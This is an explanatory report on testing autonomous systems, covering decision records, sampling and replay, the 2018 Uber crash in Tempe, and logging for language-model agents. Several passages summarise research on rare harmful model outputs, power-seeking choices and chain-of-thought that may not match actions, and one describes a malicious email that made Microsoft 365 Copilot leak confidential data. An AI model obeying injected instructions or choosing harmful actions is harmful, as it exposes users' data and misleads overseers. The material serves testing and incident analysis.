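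They also point out that engineers already approve dangerous equipment that they cannot show to be safe through repeated trials. Weapons containing explosives or propellants enter service after analyses that put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or one in ten million. Showing a rate of one in a million by testing alone would take about three million runs without a failure. Instead, engineers combine what they know about the design, the materials and the test results into an assurance argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. Flight safety and medical devices have similar procedures, and the Department of Defense guidebook recommends such arguments for autonomous systems.

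An assurance argument is only as good as its weakest step. An engineer can explain from physics why a fuse will not fire when dropped, but there may be no comparable theory for a neural network that labels bushes. A simple mechanism that limits the truck's speed would be easier to argue for than the network's labels.

Testers can also avoid the problem by claiming less. They can say that their predictions are right 99% of the time on dry gravel in daylight at up to 15 km/h, rather than in all conditions. Whoever sends the truck out then needs to know only whether those conditions hold. But each set of conditions needs its own runs. Twenty sets at 59 runs each would take 1,180 runs, and the testers would still have to sample fairly within each set, for instance across different kinds of bush.

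Separate results for each condition let users work out the overall rate for their own mix of conditions. If predictions are right 99% of the time in dry weather and 80% in rain, a unit that expects rain on a tenth of its trips can expect 97.1% overall, and one that expects rain on half of them can expect 89.5%.

### How often is an alarm right?

The mix of situations can matter even more when a system has to detect something rare. In an example from Porter and colleagues, a machine travels ahead of troops and reports whether a route contains mines. Testers try it on 100 mined routes and 100 clear ones. It reports mines on 99 of the mined routes, a sensitivity of 99%, and reports 95 of the clear ones as clear, a specificity of 95%. Its accuracy on this even mix of routes is 97%, since 194 of its 200 reports are right.

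Few places have mines on half their routes. If one route in ten is mined, 1,000 routes include 100 with mines, of which the machine detects 99. It also raises false alarms on 45 of the 900 clear routes. Only 99 of its 144 alarms are right, or 69%. If one route in a hundred is mined, most of its alarms are false:

| Share of routes with mines | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance that a route reported clear is mined |
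|---|---|---|
| One in two, as in the test | 95% | 1.0% |
| One in ten | 69% | 0.12% |
| One in a hundred | 17% | 0.01% |

The machine has the same sensitivity and specificity in all three rows. As mines become rarer, its alarms become less reliable and its reports of clear routes become more reliable. Which column matters more depends on what the troops do next. If they only have to take another road after an alarm, they may accept five false alarms for every real one, but they may also start to ignore the alarms.

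Testers don't have to reproduce the real share of mined routes. If one route in a hundred is mined, matching that share would take about 10,000 runs to test the machine on 100 mined routes. Porter and colleagues recommend testing with whatever mix is convenient, then using Bayes' theorem to correct for the real mix, or for a range of possible mixes if the real one is unknown. They add that developers should consider the real mix when choosing training data, because a signal that identifies mines well when half the examples contain them may be useless when 1% do.

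The number of runs limits the precision of this answer too. Five false alarms on 100 clear routes are consistent with an actual false-alarm rate between about 1.6% and 11%. If one route in a hundred is mined, the chance that an alarm is right could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 38%.

### Behaviour too rare to observe

Some behaviour may never occur in testing yet become common in service because people use the system so much. Developers of language models have this problem on a large scale, since they may test a model on thousands of queries before it answers billions.

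In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to forecast failures that have not yet happened. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply if asked 10,000 times. The researchers therefore measure each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it happened. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test set, convert them to a scale on which the extremes tend to fall on a straight line, and extend that line to the number of queries expected in service.

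Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-100 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has halved, from −4 to −2. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a one-in-ten chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in three. A developer could make this forecast even if the behaviour never occurred during the test.

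Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, which included test sets of only 100 queries, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000. These large relative errors were mostly in forecasts of tiny probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

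The researchers also varied the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and forecast how likely it was to choose a harmful action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. Their forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no test instruction had made the harmful choice more likely than not. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

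The forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, so Sparrow's objection applies to them too. Even with the same distribution, a small test set can lack a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion real ones would contain about 100. They also applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried.

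If a model's responses to common prompts carry little information about its responses to rare ones, a better formula will not solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models so that the line drawn from a small test set would predict the worst results in a much larger one. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for a program that crossed a grid with hidden traps. The models still did their main tasks, and their worst failures became less likely. However, this training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it cannot prepare a model for inputs that nobody has collected.

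Developers who know which query worries them can directly estimate the probability that the model will give a harmful answer to it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, they count that answer as a hundredth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

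They also found that a single answer shows little about the other answers a model might give. When the researchers took only the most likely reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one version of a request is a poor guide to another.

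A newer method works without the altered copy. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model and regularly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They choose these answers using signals from inside the model.

Vehicle testers can use the same idea by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then giving them less weight in the result. They need to know how often those situations really occur. They also need a simulator, because the method deliberately produces many failures, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that causing severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

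## What has to be recorded to confirm a decision?

The team counts a run as a match only if the truck stops with the predicted label and for the predicted reason. A camera beside the track can show that the truck stopped, but the label and the reason exist only inside its software, so the truck has to record them. They form part of the decision record, which is all the data kept about one decision, from sensor input to action.

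### What inputs and actions leave open

Porter and colleagues say that testers need to record at least the inputs the system received and the behaviour it produced. With these, testers can try to reproduce a decision or look for patterns across many runs, such as a truck stopping more often in low sun. The inputs have to come from the truck's own sensors, because written notes leave out most of what the software responds to, and test organisations don't have enough people to take notes at every test point.

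Inputs and actions alone seldom show where a decision went wrong. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. Before investigators finished their work, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible explanations. The car might have misidentified the pedestrian as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged the pedestrian's position relative to the road. It might have located the pedestrian correctly but predicted that the way would be clear in time. Or it might have detected the danger but left the braking to the safety driver because its alarms were so often false. Each explanation requires a different repair, but the camera images and the car's path would be the same in all of them. Recording the intermediate steps usually takes much less work than inferring them from many runs.

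### From the sensors to the brakes

A full record of a decision covers the system's perception, reasoning and selection, the machinery that carries out the decision, and the circumstances of the run.

| What the team records | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Sensor input, exactly as the software received it | Did the data show the bush clearly? |
| Detected objects, with a confidence for each possible label | What did perception make of the bush, and how close were the alternatives? |
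| World model | What information did the software decide from? |
| Options considered, with their scores | Did the software miss a better action, or consider it and score it lower? |
| Chosen action | What did selection pick? |
| Command sent | Did the control software translate the choice correctly? |
| Action carried out | Did the brakes and steering follow the command? |
| Software version and settings | Which system made the decision, and do earlier results still apply to it? |
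| Random seeds (the starting numbers for any random choices) | Can the team repeat steps that involved chance? |
| Operator inputs | Did a person cause or change the decision? |
| Time of each entry | In what order did things happen, and how long did each step take? |
| Independent ground truth | Did the world model match the real track? |

Confidence values are worth the extra space because the winning label alone doesn't show whether another label scored almost as high. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes TRACE, a record format that stores a confidence for every possible label, the object's position, and the sensor data that supports the identification.

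The world model can be incorrect or incomplete, and Sparrow's group warns against confusing the two. An incorrect model contradicts ground truth, for example by listing a boulder where there is a bush. An incomplete model lacks information needed for the decision, though its entries may all be correct. A vehicle might brake badly on ice because its model does not include temperature, and testers who checked only the existing entries would find nothing wrong. The instruments that establish ground truth therefore need to measure some conditions that the vehicle does not.

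TRACE also stores the conditions under which the system would have chosen a different option. In one of Temel's simulations, a warehouse robot detected a worker 1.5 metres away and stopped, recording a collision risk of 0.70. According to the record, it would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. Testers can check the distance condition by repeating the run with the worker a little further away.

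A command and the resulting action need separate entries because a machine may not carry out the command. *LogLook* (2026) describes a robot arm controlled by a language model. After every command, the system logs the gripper's height and how far it is open, or writes "NOT EXECUTED" if the program that plans the arm's movements rejected the command. These entries don't establish that the command achieved its purpose, because the gripper may have closed on the wrong cube.

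Ground truth can be the most laborious item to record. If a system reports a tank among some trees at 13:09 and the testers cannot see the spot, they need to know where every tank on the range was at that minute. Porter and colleagues find that testers often fail to record this, particularly in tests that last for days.

### One complete record

This invented record shows what might have happened at the dense bush, where the team had predicted a "vegetation" label and a stop 3 to 6 metres short because of the blocked view:

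| Entry | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:07.120, when the camera took the image; all clocks within 5 milliseconds of each other |
| Software and settings | Version 4.2.1; speed limit 15 km/h; permission to push through light brush |
| Random seed | 88213, for the path planner |
| Operator inputs | Start command at 10:41:20; nothing since |
| Sensor input | Images from all six cameras, stored without loss |
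| Detected object | Object 17, 11.8 metres ahead: "boulder" 0.52, "vegetation" 0.44, other 0.04 |
| World model | Object 17 impassable, covering the left half of the track; area behind it not visible; no person seen in the last five minutes; speed 15 km/h; full load |
| Options and scores | Stop, 0.86; steer right, 0.31, because the gap is narrow; push through, ruled out because the object is impassable |
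| Chosen action | Stop for an impassable object |
| Command sent | 10:42:07.310: brake at 1.5 m/s² |
| Action carried out | Braking at 1.4 m/s² from 10:42:07.400; halt at 10:42:10.376, an estimated 4.4 metres short |
| Ground truth | Dense bush, 1 metre high, 12.0 metres ahead at the time of the image; nobody behind it; halt 4.6 metres short |

The truck stopped where the team expected, but it applied the wrong label and stopped for the wrong reason, so the run counts as a surprise. The team can also see that the two leading labels were close, and that the wrong one ruled out pushing through. The brakes worked nearly as ordered. The software took 190 milliseconds to turn the image into a command, and the brakes took another 90 to respond.

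The team cannot tell from the record why the network scored "boulder" above "vegetation". To find out, they would have to experiment with the stored images, for example by running altered versions through the same software.

### Gauges for software

Haugh and colleagues define cognitive instrumentation as any measurement of the internal states of the software that makes a system autonomous. They compare it to the temperature, pressure and torque gauges that engineers fit to an engine for testing. Developers may remove some of the instruments after testing and leave others in place to warn of trouble in service, as engineers do with engine gauges.

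Measurements alone do not explain a decision. There are many difficult steps between knowing the numbers in the 17th layer of a neural network and being able to say that it recognises cats by their ears and colouring. A complete description of the software's state would be too complicated for anyone to understand, while a small selection may leave out what mattered. Haugh's group therefore wants researchers to find the smallest set of measurements sufficient to support an explanation.

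Porter and colleagues suggest recording more variables at first than the team expects to need. Early in testing, nobody knows which variables influence the decisions, so the team may have to record all of them. It can drop some as its decision model improves, and a system in service might record only a core set. The developers should make it possible to resume recording the others, because an update or an accident may raise new questions.

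Some researchers want systems to report the reasons for their decisions. Haugh and colleagues argue that testers would still have to measure the systems' internal states to verify those reports.

The Department of Defense recommends cognitive instrumentation as a way to distinguish coding errors from unsuitable algorithms, poor training data and faulty sensors. It warns that the necessary software is expensive to develop and that the volume of data may overwhelm testers. In its 2025 guidebook, the department also acknowledges that "resources are lacking" for the method and instead refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI by Arrieta and colleagues. Haugh and colleagues had called this instrumentation essential in 2018, but seven years later the department could not point to any dedicated tools for it.

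### Built-in recording

Measurements made inside the truck are of little use unless testers can retrieve them. Porter and colleagues propose a built-in infrastructure for recording data, or BIRD, which would include the cognitive instrumentation and everything needed to collect, transmit and store its output securely. They want the Department of Defense to formally require it for nearly all autonomous systems, because programmes that leave data handling until late in development tend to become chaotic.

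They argue mainly that a system that records itself can supply data from far more places than a test range can. Every exercise and mission would add examples of decisions in realistic conditions, including situations the testers had not thought of. Developers could also use the data to retrain all the trucks together instead of letting each learn separately and develop its own weaknesses.

An enemy who gained access to the same infrastructure might read the records to work out how the system decides, or alter them to corrupt its training or test results. Porter's group also suggests using the instrumentation to feed made-up inputs into a system during training exercises. They accept that this opens another route for attack, and would weigh the risk case by case.

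### Where to attach the recorder

Recording is easiest in software that already passes meaningful information from one part to another. If programmers wrote the truck's rules by hand, they can add a line of code that logs each rule as it applies, such as "view blocked, therefore stop". In a modular system, the recorder can copy what each module passes to the next, including the object list that perception produced.

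A single network that does the whole job has no such list to copy. Testers can record the images, the commands and the numbers that the network calculates in between, but they don't know which of those numbers matter or what they represent. There may also be a great many of them. If a network calculated 10 million two-byte values for each image, six cameras each taking 30 images a second would produce 3.6 gigabytes of intermediate values every second.

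If the team keeps the exact images and software, it often doesn't need to save all these values, because it can run the network again later and recalculate any of them. For a single network, lossless inputs are therefore more important than a large sample of its internal values.

Porter and colleagues say more research is needed to decide what to record in systems that learn by trial and error. They favour modular designs partly for this reason. A developer may still prefer a single network if it drives better, but testers will then have less information for checking why it made a decision.

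### A data budget

The truck produces far more data than it can transmit. Suppose each of its six cameras takes 30 high-definition images a second, with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and three bytes per pixel:

1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 × 6 ≈ 1.12 gigabytes per second

The images amount to about 4 terabytes an hour. A radio link of 20 megabits a second carries 2.5 megabytes a second, about 1/450 of that rate, so sending one hour of images would take nearly 19 days.

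The data the truck extracts from the images is much smaller. A list of 100 objects at 200 bytes each, updated ten times a second, needs 1.6 megabits a second. Temel estimates that a TRACE record, without the raw sensor data, takes 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision. The table uses the higher figure for the rest of the truck's decision record, and assumes 100 vehicle readings, such as speed and brake pressure, at eight bytes each.

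| Data | Megabits per second | Gigabytes per hour | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from six cameras | 8,960 | 4,030 | Store on board in tests; in service, keep only around events |
| Object list, 10 times a second | 1.6 | 0.72 | Send live and store |
| Rest of the decision record, 10 times a second | 0.4 | 0.18 | Send live and store |
| Vehicle readings, 100 times a second | 0.64 | 0.29 | Send live and store |

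All the data except the images uses about 13% of the link's capacity, and an hour of that data takes up about as much space as one second of images. The team can use some of the remaining capacity to send compressed video, so that people can watch the run and stop the truck if necessary. The truck should also store whatever it sends, in case the link fails.

Compressed video may be useless for reproducing a decision. Compression discards details that people hardly notice, and a network that scored two labels at 0.52 and 0.44 might reverse their order without those details. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore requires sensor recordings that are ideally lossless. It also requires a record of the robot's joint positions and its control software's variables over time, and a program that lets engineers move back and forth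 through a run. Engineers can then study details they had no attention to spare for during the stress of supervising a live robot.

During tests, the team can usually store every image. Fifty-nine runs of one minute each produce about 4 terabytes, which fits on a single large drive, provided the drive can write more than a gigabyte a second. A truck in service for eight hours a day would produce 32 terabytes daily, so it needs to discard most of its images.

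The truck can do this with a buffer that holds the last 30 seconds of images, about 34 gigabytes, and overwrites the oldest as new ones arrive. When something important happens, the truck saves the buffer and the next ten seconds of images. Ten such events a day would take about 450 gigabytes instead of 32 terabytes.

Defining an event is difficult. Hard braking is an obvious trigger, but it would miss the gentle stop in front of a supposed boulder. The truck could also save its images whenever the two best labels score within 0.1 of each other, which would have recorded that decision. No trigger based on the truck's perception will save the images of a pedestrian the truck never detected. Saving a random minute of every hour, at about 67 gigabytes per minute, would give testers some chance of finding such cases and a fair sample of ordinary driving.

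Temel calculates that 100,000 robots running around the clock would generate more than 30 petabytes of records in six months, even without raw images. He proposes keeping full records for 24 hours, then keeping them only for flagged decisions and summarizing the rest. Compression might reduce the total to between 2 and 5 petabytes, though he has not tested this at scale. Investigators who examine an unflagged decision a week later would have only its summary.

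### Clocks that disagree

In the example, the truck estimated that the bush was 11.8 metres ahead, while the survey gave 12.0. At 15 km/h the truck covers those 20 centimetres in 48 milliseconds, so a 48-millisecond offset between its clock and the clock on the team's instruments could produce the same difference even if perception had measured the distance perfectly. Because the clocks agreed to within 5 milliseconds, clock error can account for only 2 centimetres, and the team can attribute most of the difference to perception or to the survey.

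The tolerance for clock error depends on speed. A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so an error too small to matter for the truck could make the record show the car in the wrong lane during a turn. Clock errors can also put events in the wrong order. If the brake computer's clock runs 200 milliseconds behind the camera's, the record will show the truck braking before it sent the command.

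All the clocks need repeated correction during a long test, because an ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts in a million will be 72 milliseconds out after an hour. Teams usually correct them from a shared source, such as satellite time, and log the size of each correction. The truck also needs to timestamp each image when the camera takes it, because the delay before the image reaches storage may vary. As a check, the team can flash a lamp that all the cameras can see and compare the times they record for it.

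### Gaps in the record

Recorders are most likely to lose data when a decision is difficult, because a busy scene produces more objects, longer lists of options and more work for the processor. In Temel's simulation, five of 500 records had gaps because the system ran out of time to write them under heavy load, and others lost part of their rationale when a temporary store overflowed.

Temel counts a decision as reconstructable if its record contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale. He does not check whether the rationale is true. He reports a success rate of 98.1%, but also says 23 of the 500 records were incomplete, which would make the rate 95.4%. Neither figure predicts how often a real robot's records would be incomplete, because he set the failure rates himself, such as 2% for cut-off rationales.

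The team can at least make gaps visible by numbering the records, so that a jump from 4,070 to 4,073 shows that two are missing. Without numbers, a missing object list might look like a moment when the truck detected nothing. The most important entries should also reach permanent storage within a fraction of a second, because a crash that cuts the power will erase temporary memory.

### When recording changes the system

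A truck can carry a rack of drives, but half a kilogram of recording equipment adds 10% to the weight of a five-kilogram drone. The extra weight shortens the drone's flight and may change how it handles. Sparrow and colleagues expect limits on space, weight and power to restrict instrumentation on many military systems. A team with a small drone might record every image in simulation, then keep only the object list and a few images per second in flight.

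Recording also takes processing time. The Department of Defense warns that observing a running program usually slows it down. It gives this warning in its advice on runtime assurance, where a simpler, trusted monitor takes over when a system is about to leave set safety limits. In Temel's simulation, the robot had 100 milliseconds for each decision, and TRACE added only 0.12 milliseconds. That figure is for small text records, and saving a gigabyte of images a second could take much longer.

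A short delay caused by recording may be harmless in itself. If it postponed the truck's braking by 50 milliseconds, the truck would stop 21 centimetres further on. But if recording makes the processor fall behind, it may start skipping images. The network might then label the bush from a different image and reach a different answer, in which case the team would be confirming the decisions of a system that behaves differently without the recorder.

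Testers can check whether the recorder affects the truck's decisions or their timing by running the same scenarios in a simulator, on the truck's own computer, with the recorder on and off. If it does, they can move it to a separate computer that copies the data as it passes. They can also leave the recorder in the finished product, so that the system in service is the one they tested.

### Logs of language-model agents

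Language-model agents work mostly with text, so their records are tiny compared with the truck's. A million tokens, the word fragments that models process, is about 4 megabytes of English, which the truck's cameras produce in 4 milliseconds. Testers can therefore keep every word. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to explain an agent's harmful actions, and most of it corresponds to something in the truck's record.

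| Truck | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Sensor input | The user's prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and every document or web page the agent reads |
| World model | The text in front of the model at each step, including saved memories |
| Options and scores | Written reasoning, if the model produces it |
| Command sent | The tool call, with all its details |
| Action carried out | The tool's response, including errors |
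| Ground truth | The state of files, accounts and databases before and after |
| Version, settings and seed | Versions of the model, the tools and the connecting software; the seed; the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the output |

The last row is less useful for a model than for the truck, because it does not guarantee that the model will repeat its answer. Written reasoning is also a weaker record than a list of scores, since it may not reflect what produced the action.

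The record has to include the state of the environment, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent is asked to buy one printer and two arrive. Its log shows a single correct order, and only a record of the shopping basket from before the run would show that a printer was already in it. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it. They note that a log of what an agent saw in a web browser may not show what the user had agreed to in an earlier session.

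The connecting software, or scaffolding, needs its own log. This software assembles the prompts and passes text between the model and its tools, and it may shorten that text. If a programming agent fails to fix a bug, the model may have misread the error message, or the scaffolding may have cut the message short. Testers can tell which happened only if they have both the tool's full output and the text that reached the model.

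In 2025, researchers showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell's group could not tell from the public accounts whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the email's hidden instructions from the user's requests, or had recognized the hidden instructions and followed them anyway. As with the Uber crash, the input and the result were known, but not the steps between them. The group says investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning.

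Testers also need older logs when an agent has memory. The agent may act on a note it saved months earlier, and testers need the log of that earlier session to find out where the note came from. Companies often delete such logs much sooner. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025.

Developers have begun to agree on a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets conventions for software telemetry, has defined standard names for the details of each call to a model. A separate set, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, covers agents, including entries for creating an agent, starting it and running a tool. The conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by August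 21.

The version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* from before the move required software to log the type of operation, the provider and, where available, the requested model and the seed. It recommended logging the temperature, the number of tokens, and the name of the model that responded, which may differ from the one requested. Logging prompts, standing instructions and outputs was optional because they are likely to contain private information. It advised against logging descriptions of the agent's tools by default because they can be long.

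A developer who kept the defaults would therefore know which model ran and how many tokens it used, but not the prompts or the responses. That is less than Porter's bare minimum of inputs and behaviour. The defaults make sense for a company that wants to monitor costs and speed without storing its customers' messages. Testers who use invented data don't have that privacy problem, so they should switch on the optional fields before the first run.

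## How is a surprising decision traced to its cause?

The truck stopped at the dense bush, as the team had predicted, but its record shows that it misidentified the bush as a boulder. A dirty camera, a poorly trained network or a badly written rule can each cause the same stop. Each needs a different repair, so the team has to find out which part of the decision went wrong.

### From the sensors to the training data

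Sparrow and colleagues describe several pairs of causes that testers need to tell apart. A team can work through these pairs in the order in which data passes through the machine, although they are not presented as a numbered procedure. It makes little sense to blame the machine's reasoning before checking what information it received.

| Which was it? | What the team compares |
|---|---|
| Sensor fault or flawed perception | Raw sensor input with ground truth. If the stored image shows the bush clearly, the camera worked. |
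| Flawed perception or poor reasoning | The list of detected objects with ground truth. If it has a bush in the right place, perception worked. |
| Poor reasoning or a bad choice | The system's conclusions, such as what it can drive over, with the facts. If they are right and the action still conflicts with its orders, it made a bad choice. |
| Incorrect or incomplete world model | Each entry with ground truth, then the conditions that the team measured but the model leaves out. |
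| Bad algorithm or bad training data | The training examples with the situation that went wrong, then the results of retraining with other examples or another algorithm. |

In the truck's case, the stored image shows the bush clearly, so the camera worked. The bush appears as "boulder" in the object list, so perception failed and left the world model incorrect. The later stages handled the label correctly.

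A machine's world model is usually nothing like a person's description of the scene, so someone has to translate it before comparing it with ground truth. The team also needs to know which errors matter to the later stages. An error of 20 centimetres in the distance to the bush is harmless if the truck stops 4 metres short, but it could matter in a narrow gap.

An incomplete world model may lack a type of information entirely or hold it in too little detail. Sparrow and colleagues point out that knowing it has rained in the past week is less useful for braking than knowing it has been raining for half an hour. Testers may need experiments to find out which gap the model has. They should do this early in development, because the remedy may be an extra sensor.

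Problems with the training data and problems with the choice of algorithm are the hardest to tell apart, because the record of the run contains neither the training data nor the reasons for choosing the algorithm. Suppose the only cats in an image classifier's training pictures are house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly on cougars, even if its design is sound and its code has no bugs. The truck's developers could check how many dense bushes their training set contains, add more and retrain the network. If the network still confuses bushes with boulders, they have more reason to suspect the algorithm.

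Rare objects make this check less reliable. Developers often repeat the few examples they have until the training set is balanced. The data they hold back for testing may then contain the same examples, so the network may score well even if it cannot recognise new ones.

Engineers may find the cause of a surprising decision and still be unable to fix it. Sparrow and colleagues describe a radar that detects targets by their movement. If it misses a fast vehicle, something is broken and engineers can probably fix it. For slow vehicles, lowering the detection threshold catches more of them but also produces more false alarms from things moving in the wind. A stationary vehicle may look the same as its background, in which case no design with that sensor will detect it. The truck's developers might face a similar trade-off if making the network more likely to classify objects as vegetation also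 made the truck drive into some boulders.

### Replaying the decision

The team can also experiment on the decision through replay, which means feeding the recorded inputs back into the same software, either to reproduce the decision or to see what changes it.

The first replay should use the same images, software version, settings and random seed as the original run, and the network should again score "boulder" at 0.52 and "vegetation" at 0.44. If it doesn't, the record lacks something that affected the decision, such as which images the processor skipped when it was busy. The team should find out what is missing before experimenting, because otherwise it will be examining a different decision.

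The team then changes one input or module at a time. The results might look like this:

| Change | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Boulder" 0.52; stops for an impassable object | The record is complete enough to use |
| Brighten the image | "Boulder" 0.50; stops for an impassable object | Dull light is not the main cause |
| Colour the bush's grey dead branches green | "Vegetation" 0.81; stops because its view is blocked | The network took the grey branches for rock |
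| Use the previous version of the network | "Vegetation" 0.77; stops because its view is blocked | The last update introduced the problem |
| Change the label to "vegetation" by hand | Stops because its view is blocked | Reasoning and selection work as the team predicted |

The truck stops in every row. A team that compared only actions would conclude that the label made no difference, but either of two reasons was enough to make the truck stop. It would drive on only if the team corrected the label and cleared the view in the same replay.

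Sometimes a decision depends on several necessary conditions. Here, removing either the grey branches or the new network prevents the wrong label, so both are causes. The developers can change only the network.

Replay stops working once the changed software acts differently from the original. Suppose a new version brakes at 1.5 m/s² where the old one kept driving. The truck would be 75 centimetres behind its recorded position after one second and 3 metres behind after two. The recorded images would still show the bush approaching at the old speed, so any decisions based on them would be unreliable. People might also have reacted differently, for instance by stepping out when they saw the truck slow down. From the moment the new version brakes, the team needs a simulator, which relies on assumptions about how the world responds.

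Language-model agents reach this limit as soon as they send a tool a request that has no recorded reply. Their answers also vary between runs, so the team has to replay each version many times and compare how often the decision occurs.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing killed a woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), more than a year after Sparrow and colleagues listed their possible explanations.

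Uber gave the investigators a playback of the sensor data and the car's movements, which they used to build a timeline. They could check the movement data against separate recorders that Volvo had built into the car, and the two agreed.

The software gave each object a label and usually a goal based on that label. For example, a vehicle in a lane had the goal of continuing along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

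| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
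| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer round it; the car suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the car sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The safety driver takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected the woman for more than five seconds, but each time it changed her label, it treated her as if she had just appeared. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It might still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, but it never labelled her as one.

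Uber delayed the braking deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In any emergency, the software paused for a second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It could then brake hard only if this would prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe. It also could not increase its braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. At that rate it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s², but it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

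The timeline makes it possible to check each of the explanations from 2018:

| Explanation | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| The car took her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag | Partly right. It mislabelled her throughout, and objects labelled "other" mattered only if they were directly in its path. |
| It misjudged her position relative to the road | Ruled out, as far as the published timeline shows. The software placed her outside the car's path, then partly in it, then fully in it. |
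| It predicted that she would be out of the way in time | Ruled out. It never predicted that she would cross. |
| It recognised the danger but left the braking to the safety driver because of false alarms | Right, but only about the last 1.2 seconds. |

None of these explanations mentioned the discarded positions, so a team could have looked for evidence for each one and still missed one of the main faults. Even the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reported in ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision*, listed only a sequence of unknown object, vehicle and bicycle. That summary left out the repeated switching that kept erasing her position history.

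The diagnosis starts with the sensors, which worked well. Radar and lidar both detected the pedestrian, and the system reported no sensor failures. The perception stage mislabeled her, but the reasoning stage made this error much worse by relying heavily on the labels. Better labels would have helped, and so would keeping her earlier positions when the label changed, as Uber's software later did. The software had worked as its designers intended, so a search for coding errors would have missed the problem.

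Uber also stopped suppressing braking in emergencies. It told the NTSB that this had not increased false alarms at its new maximum test speed of 25 mph, so the trade-off between caution and false alarms may have been less severe than Uber had feared. It could be worse at the 45 mph allowed in Tempe.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a replay in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version correctly identified the pedestrian about 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Four seconds before that time, the car was about 76 metres away, and average braking of 2.6 m/s² would have stopped it in time, so the result depends little on how she would have reacted. But the new version contained many changes, and the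 replay alone is not enough to tell which of them made the difference.

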